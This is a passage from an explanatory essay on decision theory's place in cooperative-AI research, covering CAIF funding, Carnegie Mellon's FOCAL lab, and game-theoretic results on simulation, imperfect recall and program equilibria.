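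The 27 properties on the list include "Rationality and decision theory", which covers whether an agent can work out what would be rational for itself and others, and whether it follows a specific decision theory. Tilli uses the dataset on Newcomb-like problems by Oesterheld and colleagues as an example of how to measure such a property, and thanks Oesterheld for comments. Tilli treats the theory an agent follows as something to find out about it, like its honesty or how easily others can exploit it, and does not say which theory it ought to follow, the question in dispute on the forum.

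Decision theory has a similar place in the work of CAIF's fellows. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a comparison of four ways to make cooperation rational for agents that care only about their own payoffs: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. Six language models made more than 50,000 decisions. They averaged 0.072 with none of the four and 0.801 with contracts, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

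A contract changes the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might get 2 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If both players agree that a lone defector will pay the other player 2, the lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Each player now gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so even a causal decision theorist cooperates. The other three methods also give agents ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. Cooperation between similar agents does draw on evidential decision theory in this work, and Tewolde describes it as one of several further methods to add to the comparison. If contracts and mediators are available and work well, the designer of a marketplace for AI agents may never need to know which decision theory the agents follow.

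The grants are the best evidence that the field moved away from decision theory. CAIF has published no grant with decision theory in its summary since FOCAL's in 2021. Decision theory was not a named area in the sections of the 2025 call that set out its priorities, or in the 2026 call. Descriptions of the main funder's interests no longer mention it either. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's strategy for 2024, Norman and Hammond cite war, climate change and the spread of AI agents as reasons the field is needed, but do not mention decision theory.

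However, CAIF's list leaves out some of what the funder spent. CERR gave $3 million directly to Carnegie Mellon for FOCAL. Together with CAIF's $500,000, that makes $3.5 million, more than CAIF's other 16 grants combined. Not all of it was for decision theory, but it was the largest commitment to a lab with the subject in its stated purpose. The funder may have considered this part of the field adequately funded. Work on decision theory is also cheap, since it needs salaries but little computing power. In March 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund paid just £1,200 for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents, meaning interactions without causal contact.

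Researchers can now get funding to study what language models do in Newcomb-like problems, because the results concern systems that people use. Funding is harder to find for the question that Yudkowsky and Dai began with, how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy it, and the field seems to have left that question to a few specialists. The awards from the 2026 call could change this. Its priority area on infrastructure includes commitment, so a proposal about agents that read each other's code would be eligible even if it didn't mention decision theory.

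## The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon

CAIF and its main funder gave Carnegie Mellon $3.5 million for the lab. It was the first university lab to take up the forums' questions with decision theory in its stated purpose. CHAI also had professors and doctoral students, but they spent nearly all their time on other subjects.

### Setting up the lab

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) named the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) in its *Announcements* as the recipient of its first major grant, of $500,000. The lab's other $3 million came from CERR, CAIF's main funder. The announcement describes the lab's goal as creating foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation, while CAIF's list of grants refers to foundations of "decision and game theory". The difference matters little in practice, because anyone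 who asks how agents should play a game when they can copy or read each other soon has to ask how each agent should choose.

The lab's first advertisement for a postdoctoral fellow, with a deadline of 20 November 2021, appeared in the job notices of the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, as *Postdoc in Game and Decision Theory for AI, Carnegie Mellon University (USA)*. The ideal candidate would have a strong background in fields including game theory, multi-agent systems and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. Formal epistemologists usually work in philosophy departments, so this was an unusual request from a computer science department.

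Vincent Conitzer, the lab's director, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 under Tuomas Sandholm. Sandholm, who was still there, later helped to recruit him from Duke, where Conitzer was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. Carnegie Mellon announced his return for autumn 2022 in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. His main post was in computer science, with further appointments in machine learning, philosophy and the business school, and he kept a part-time post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He told the university that few independent AI systems interacted yet, but that many more soon would.

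### Conitzer's earlier work

Conitzer had published on decision theory for years before either donor supported him. His CV lists three papers from 2015 on self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is, or which of several copies one is.

The standard puzzle in that field is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experiment ran many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

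In one of three 2015 papers, Conitzer gave a counterexample to a halfer rule. In another, he constructed a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists in Beauty's position, meaning a set of bets that they would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In the third, he asked whether one can work backwards from rational choices to the right beliefs.

In 2021 he and Oesterheld argued against causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box the buyer was not predicted to take. Since the seller never predicts that the buyer will take both, at least one box contains $3, and so at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing it. A causal decision theorist values that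 box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left it empty, so the box is worth only 75 cents on average. The buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase and would do so every day the seller came back, whereas an evidential decision theorist would buy neither box.

Conitzer thus arrived at FOCAL having published arguments against both of the main schools. The 2015 papers came out three years before Oesterheld became his student and six years before the gifts. The National Science Foundation had also funded related work, giving Conitzer an estimated $400,000 over three years from September 2018 for a project called "Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence". The same phrase comes first among the research directions he gives for FOCAL in Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*,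 followed by open-source game theory, multi-agent learning, decision-theoretic foundations for game theory, and self-locating beliefs. The donors therefore expanded an existing programme. According to the CV, both gifts started in January 2022 and were to last three to five years, which works out at between $0.7 million and $1.2 million a year, compared with about $133,000 a year from the federal grant.

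### Staff, teaching and money

In October 2023 Oesterheld told Filan (2023) that he thought the lab had one postdoc and five doctoral students. The following month, Carnegie Mellon University (2023) advertised for another postdoc for the lab, which it still described as new.

Oesterheld also explained that applicants to the lab went through the ordinary computer science admissions process, where having written a paper helped. They could also work with him first, because he had mentored summer fellows at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a student-oriented programme in England. Both people and research came to the lab this way. Emery Cooper, for example, began the lab's later paper on simulation-based programs while working for CLR. Other members came by more conventional routes. Emanuel Tewolde, one of Conitzer's doctoral students, had studied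 mathematics in London and Darmstadt.

CAIF's grant also covered workshops, an online seminar series and visitors such as Nathaniel Sauerberg. In spring 2025 the lab taught a course called Foundations of Cooperative AI, which FOCAL describes as a bit broader than its research. A course can bring these questions to students who have never visited the forums and have no prior interest in Newcomb's problem.

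Oesterheld, the best-known person to bring these questions into a university, has now taken them to Redwood Research, a nonprofit. He is the only departing member whose next job is on record.

The lab's funding in 2026 is less clear. CAIF lists its grant as running from 2021 to 2025, and the lists it had published by July 2025 show no renewal. CERR's gift was six times as large. It would last until about the end of 2026 if it ran for the full five years, but it ended in early 2025 if it ran for three. No available record shows which. CAIF's doctoral fellowships for Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker support individuals rather than the lab. The lab most likely relies on a mixture of what remains of the founding gift, fellowships and ordinary university funding, but this is an inference from the dates.

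The lab has kept publishing. ML Anthology's *Conitzer, Vincent* lists three papers at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They concern a learning method for certain games, rules for choosing a voting rule, and models of how people make moral decisions. Judging by their titles, none of them is about decision theory. Conitzer's group has always also worked on elections, auctions and ethics, so the lab's total output is a poor measure of how much attention the forum's questions receive.

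### A research agenda for the game theory of AI agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) set out the lab's programme in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a paper at AAAI, one of the large general AI conferences. They start with the objection that no one would need game theory if engineers aligned every AI system with what people want.

Their answer is a game in which two almost perfectly aligned agents produce the worst possible result. The agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the worse part, and people care only about that overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so 7 is not stable. The other agent then has a reason to drop to 5, and this continues until both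 choose 0 and get 2. This is the only equilibrium, and ordinary learning algorithms that maximize their own payoff would converge to it. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the stakes without changing the result.

Economists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma, and human players often do better than the theory predicts. The example therefore shows that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a good outcome, but not that a bad one is likely. In a December 2023 talk, also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described a real case in which two Amazon booksellers used programs that set prices based on each other's. One always charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price. The price of a textbook on fly genetics rose to $24 million before anyone stopped it. Starting from $35, reaching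 that price would take roughly 60 rounds.

The agenda then surveys ways AI agents might cooperate, beginning with those that suit people and ending with those that suit only software. In a repeated game, players can punish defection later. But a nuclear war happens only once, and repeated games have so many equilibria that players may not settle on a good one. Players can also disarm by taking turns giving up options in a way the other side can check. Conitzer and an earlier student of his, Yuan Deng, had shown that it is computationally hard in general to tell whether disarmament can succeed, but that it always can if the players can rule out acting at random. Two programmers could do this by taking turns adding lines of code.

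Conitzer and Oesterheld then turn to copies, and describe how evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory disagree about a prisoner's dilemma against a similar program. They do not settle the dispute, but complain that the philosophical literature gives little guidance to anyone who wants to build an agent that follows EDT. They thereby move from asking which theory is right to asking which learning methods produce which behaviour, a question that a computer science student can write a thesis on.

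To illustrate agents that read each other's code, they imagine two charitable funds, each run by open-source AI and each with $10,000 left to give. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But if one cleans its own streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma. The example is less contrived than most because donors might well demand that a charity's software be open to inspection.

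The agenda also covers agents that do not know which copy they are, Conitzer's subject from 2015. This matters in practice because an agent that cannot tell whether it is in a test or in the real world has a reason to act in a way it would want to act in either case.

### Paying to simulate another player

The lab's work on simulation is about testing an agent before trusting it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company called Bobble invest it through an AI assistant. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes the original sum and the profit, gaining $150,000, and Alice loses everything. Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines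 and neither gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the code in isolation and see whether the assistant will cooperate. If she always trusted Bobble without checking, Bobble would defect. If she always paid for the check, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting the fee. So in equilibrium, both act partly at random.

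Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. If Bobble defects, it succeeds only when she trusts blindly, so it can expect $150,000/6, or $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating. Bobble defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts blindly, she can expect 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, or $16,250. If she simulates, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases and always pays the fee, so she can also expect $16,250. Both players do much better than when Alice walks out.

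The same calculation works for other fees:

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 83% | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| More than $20,000 | Never; she walks out | – | $0 | $0 |

A lower simulation fee makes Bobble more honest but, surprisingly, doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates as often as it takes to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't include her fee. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, except at a limited number of fees where the equilibrium jumps.

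They also prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The players may not reach it, because even with a fee of $7,000 there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks out without checking. That equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate.

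In other games, simulation does harm. Suppose two partners could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one of them would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The other would never try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. But a partner who can easily simulate the account owner's choice of password can steal the money. The account owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both lose the earnings. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the player who simulates.

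Being able to simulate can even hurt the player who has the ability. In one small game, the row player chooses up or down and the column player left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses down and gets 2. But if the row player is sure to see the column player's choice before moving, the column player chooses right, because the row player's best reply is then up. This gives the column player 2 instead of 1 and the row player 1 instead of 2. A player known to be well informed is easier to exploit, because others can rely on that player to adapt to whatever they do.

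No simple rule tells us when simulation helps and when it harms. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones. But if no two outcomes give the same payoff and simulating lowers the simulating player's payoff only slightly, one can quickly find all the equilibria and compare them.

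The trust game resembles Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the second box only after foreseeing that the agent will take it alone, just as Alice hands over her savings only after seeing that the assistant will cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues point out this similarity and explain how their games differ. In the philosophical literature, the predictor always predicts and always responds in the same way, and the question is how the agent should choose. In their games, the predictor is also a player and has to decide whether predicting is worth the money. They can therefore use ordinary game theory without having to answer the philosophical question.

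The model makes strong assumptions. Alice has to simulate the same assistant that will later handle her money, although Bobble might show her false code or change the code afterwards. The assistant must be unable to tell whether it is being simulated, which becomes harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable. The simulation also has to predict any random choice the assistant makes.

A later paper from the same line of work, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), drops this last assumption and loses most of the favourable result. In its trust game, cooperation gives each player 20, while defection gives Alice −100 and Bob, who sends the robot, 100. Suppose simulating Bob's robot shows Alice only the probability that it will cooperate. If she is sure to simulate it, Bob's best plan is to set that probability at five sixths or slightly more.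 At five sixths, trusting the robot is worth 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0 to her, so she is just willing to trust it, and the robot defects as often as it can without losing her trust. Since simulating the robot gains her nothing, she will not pay to do it, and cooperation collapses. Simulation can help again if Alice is able to trust the robot with only part of her money. The favourable result of 2023 therefore depends on the other side being able to predict an agent's random choices. That is realistic for a program that draws its random numbers from a known seed, but not for one with access to a good hardware source.

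### Drivers who forget

If someone simulates an agent many times and the agent remembers none of it, the agent faces the same decision repeatedly without knowing which occasion this is. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Their standard example is the absentminded driver from Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper.

A driver has to pass two identical exits and, at each one, cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second, which leads home, is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves therefore gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. The driver can do better by continuing at each exit with some probability *p*, which gives an expected payoff of 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*². The highest expected payoff is 4/3, when *p* is two thirds.

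That is the best plan to make before setting out. Whether the driver still has reason to follow it on reaching an exit depends on the probabilities the driver assigns to being at each exit and on which decision theory the driver uses.

A causal decision theorist with a thirder's beliefs is indifferent between leaving and continuing, and so can keep to the plan. The driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so the thirder puts the probability of being at the first exit at 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%. Causal reasoning treats what happens at the other exit as fixed. Leaving is worth 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, so its expected value is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first it is worth 2, because the driver will then leave at the next exit a third of the time and miss it otherwise. The expected value of continuing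 is therefore also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

An evidential decision theorist reasons that the driver makes the same decision at both exits. With the same 60%, changing *p* at both exits gives 0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*), which is highest when *p* is one third. The driver would abandon the plan that was best when the trip began, having learned only that there is an exit here, which was already certain. An evidential driver with a halfer's beliefs avoids this mistake. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so this driver learns nothing from seeing one, and the best *p* is still two thirds.

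Decision theories therefore pair with particular rules for self-locating belief. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) builds an equilibrium concept on each of two good pairs, causal decision theory with "generalized thirding" and evidential decision theory with "generalized double halving". The two concepts coincide in any game where a player never meets the same decision twice in one play, because there is then no other occasion for the player's choice to be evidence about.

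When the same decision can recur, the pairs differ in how good their equilibria are and how hard those equilibria are to find. Expected payoff in these games is a polynomial in the player's probabilities, like 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver, but larger games have many variables. A causal equilibrium is a point where, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities improves the polynomial. Finding one is about as hard as finding a point where gradient descent comes to rest. An evidential equilibrium must be the best choice at each decision, given the choices at the others, even when compared with choices far from the current one. Finding one is NP-hard, so most computer scientists do not expect a fast general method to exist.

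The evidential agent's task is harder because the agent must consider what its choice now implies about its choices on other occasions. Suppose a forgetful player must choose the same option twice to get any reward, and the reward for A is larger than the reward for B. A causal reasoner who expects to choose B on the other occasion also chooses B now, and gets stuck as the learners of Bell and colleagues could. An evidential reasoner chooses A, because choosing it now means choosing it both times. Evidential decision theory therefore leads to the better choice in this game but is computationally more demanding in general, a trade-off that the old dispute over Newcomb's problem had given nobody a reason to notice.

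*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players. The group included Oesterheld, Conitzer, Conitzer's former advisor Sandholm, and researchers at Yale and Oxford. The paper compares ordinary Nash equilibrium with causal and evidential versions in which each player's successive selves choose separately. The problems it studies range from efficiently solvable to probably harder than anything in NP. The analysis also covers games between teams whose members can hardly communicate, since such a team is much like one player who keeps forgetting. This gives readers with no interest in decision theory a reason to care about the results.

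These questions predate FOCAL. In a 2016 forum post, Jessica Taylor made the basic point that causal reasoners with a thirder's beliefs can always stick to the best plan. The lab added the question of how hard the answers are to compute.

### Programs that simulate each other

In the trust game, only Alice can look. If both players are programs that run each other, the simulations may never end. Oesterheld had found a simple solution before the lab opened, and the 2023 agenda presents it. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move.

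When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end, after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, the one above it copies that, and so on up the chain, so both original programs cooperate. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program. For example, with the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, a program that always defects gets 3 in the 1% of cases where its opponent cooperates immediately and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

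This removes the main weakness of Tennenholtz's solution, because the program responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. It also needs no search for proofs, unlike FairBot and its successors. But it works for only a limited range of outcomes, and it fails with three players. Each program would simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level and may never stop growing.

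Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer address both problems in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which they presented at AAAI in 2025. Their main finding is that the outcomes the programs can support depend on whether they share a source of randomness, such as public coin tosses. If they do, all the simulations at a given depth can stop at the same moment, and the programs can support essentially every outcome that Tennenholtz's brittle programs can, with any number of players. Without shared randomness, they can still support many more outcomes than εGroundedFairBot, but the researchers prove that no simulation-based programs can support the full range. Designers who want agents to cooperate by simulating each other therefore have a practical reason to give them a shared source of randomness.

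The paper had the same main funders as the one on similarity-based cooperation. Because Cooper began it at CLR, it is one of the better-documented cases of work moving from a nonprofit to a university lab. But its subject was already academic, since it starts from Tennenholtz's definition and answers a question about his theorem.

### The Agent Foundations conferences

Researchers closer to MIRI's tradition have also met at Carnegie Mellon. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, an announcement on LessWrong, invited applications for a conference from 3 to 7 March 2025 with 30 to 40 attendees. Attendance and meals were free, but attendees paid for their own travel and accommodation. The organisers welcomed papers.

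Decision theory had a prominent place in the programme. Possible topics included updateless and other logical decision theories, the dispute between those theories and the causal and evidential ones, logical counterfactuals, logical inductors, and acausal trade, in which agents with no causal contact each do what the other would want. The announcement included the advice to "never give in to acausal blackmail". Most of this would have fit in at a MIRI workshop ten years earlier. The agenda still included the original question of how an agent should choose when others can predict it, which FOCAL's researchers had mostly replaced with questions about which program to submit or which equilibrium is easier to find.

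A year later Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical research on AI alignment, ran Agent Foundations 2026 at the university from 2 to 6 March. It planned for about 35 attendees and described the subject as fundamental, mathematical research into agency. The conference was the third in its series, and the first was probably in 2023, since one reader of the 2025 announcement remembered a conference that year.

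Iliad therefore organised the 2026 conference, while the 2025 announcement names no organiser. Neither year's announcement mentions FOCAL or Conitzer as a host, sponsor or speaker. Members of the lab may well have attended, since the conference was on their subject and at their university, but the venue alone does not show that the lab had a role in it.
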